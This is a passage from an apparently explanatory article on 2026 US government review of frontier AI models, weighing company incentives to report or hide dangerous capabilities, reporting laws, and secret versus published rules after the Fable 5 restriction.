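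Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that arbitrary bans will teach companies to keep quiet. They call the result "governance by streetlight", in which officials respond to whatever they happen to learn about but not to what developers manage to hide, which puts honest companies at a disadvantage.

A company can have a financial incentive to hide a dangerous capability from the government. In a hypothetical case, a company discovers that its unreleased model can do something dangerous, and a suspension would cost it $300 million. If it tells the government, it expects a 20% chance of suspension, for an average loss of $60 million. If it says nothing, it expects a 10% chance that officials will find out and suspend the model anyway, for an average loss of $30 million.

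The usual remedy, a law requiring every developer to report, would make reporting cheaper than silence in the example only if the fine for hiding a danger exceeded $300 million. The $1 million maximum under California's SB 53 would raise the average cost of silence only from $30 million to $30.1 million. The government could also make reporting less risky. If clear rules cut the chance of suspension after an honest report from 20% to 5%, reporting would cost the company $15 million on average, less than silence even without a fine.

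Aviation uses the second method. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their accidental mistakes to NASA, which has no power to ground them. The aviation regulator generally does not punish pilots who file within ten days. Leicht likewise mentions a body for AI modelled on the US agency that investigates plane crashes. That agency can demand evidence but does not write or enforce the rules.

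A reporting law would also have to require tests, which President Biden's 2023 order did not. Whistleblower protection would still matter, because some companies would break the law if they thought they could get away with it.

Events in 2026 don't clearly support the prediction that companies will fall silent. After the June shutdown, Anthropic promised to tell officials about serious jailbreaks more quickly, and OpenAI publicly announced that Astra had reached its highest danger level. Leicht thinks fear has made developers consult the government more, and writes that "no sane AI developer" will now simply release a frontier model. Companies have every reason to ask before a launch because they can't hide one, but fear may still lead them to hide test results from models that only their own staff use, since nobody outside would know.

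The framework may add another reason for reluctance. During a review of up to 30 days, developers would have to keep the model in a high-security environment and limit employees' access to it, according to Axios. That makes theft less likely, but a company that relies on its newest model for research would lose up to a month's use of it. Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. The government would then learn of a dangerous ability late, possibly after staff had used the model for months.

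### Published rules or secret decisions

Officials who decide each case in private can act quickly. Lutnick restricted Fable 5 three days after its launch, whereas agencies usually take months to write a regulation. Courts can be even slower. Bernstein waited more than four years for his appeal ruling. At that pace, an AI model would be obsolete before a judge decided whether the government could restrict it.

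A published law could allow fast action too, if it set a deadline for review. American judges can issue an emergency order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days unless they extend it. A similar rule for AI would have let the government suspend Fable 5 on 12 June and required the government to present its evidence by 26 June, four days before it withdrew the controls.

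The evidence is also more likely to be right if someone outside the government can challenge it. Anthropic argued that several public models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, and a judge could have asked CAISI to check that claim within days. Secrecy helps accuracy in one way, by letting officials use knowledge of real attacks that they could never publish. But judges can examine classified evidence in private, so a company can have a fair hearing without the public learning how to break into targets such as power stations.

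Secret decisions are most vulnerable to favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving his own party early access to a powerful model before an election while denying it to the other party, or holding back a company that competes with one his family has invested in. No evidence has emerged that either has happened. Leicht and Phillips-Robins make the milder complaint that passing the government's review may depend as much on good relations with officials as on safety. Published criteria would not prevent this, but a company that met them and was still restricted could cite them in court.

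Secrecy about the exact threshold for a covered model is easier to defend, because a developer that knew the threshold might aim just below it. The June order did not classify the rest of the framework, but a White House official told Axios that the administration did not have to broadcast it just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework and the legal reasoning behind it, according to Semafor.

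Nuclear law was more open in this respect. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 protected some of the world's most dangerous secrets, but anyone could read what it prohibited, who made the decisions and what the penalties were.
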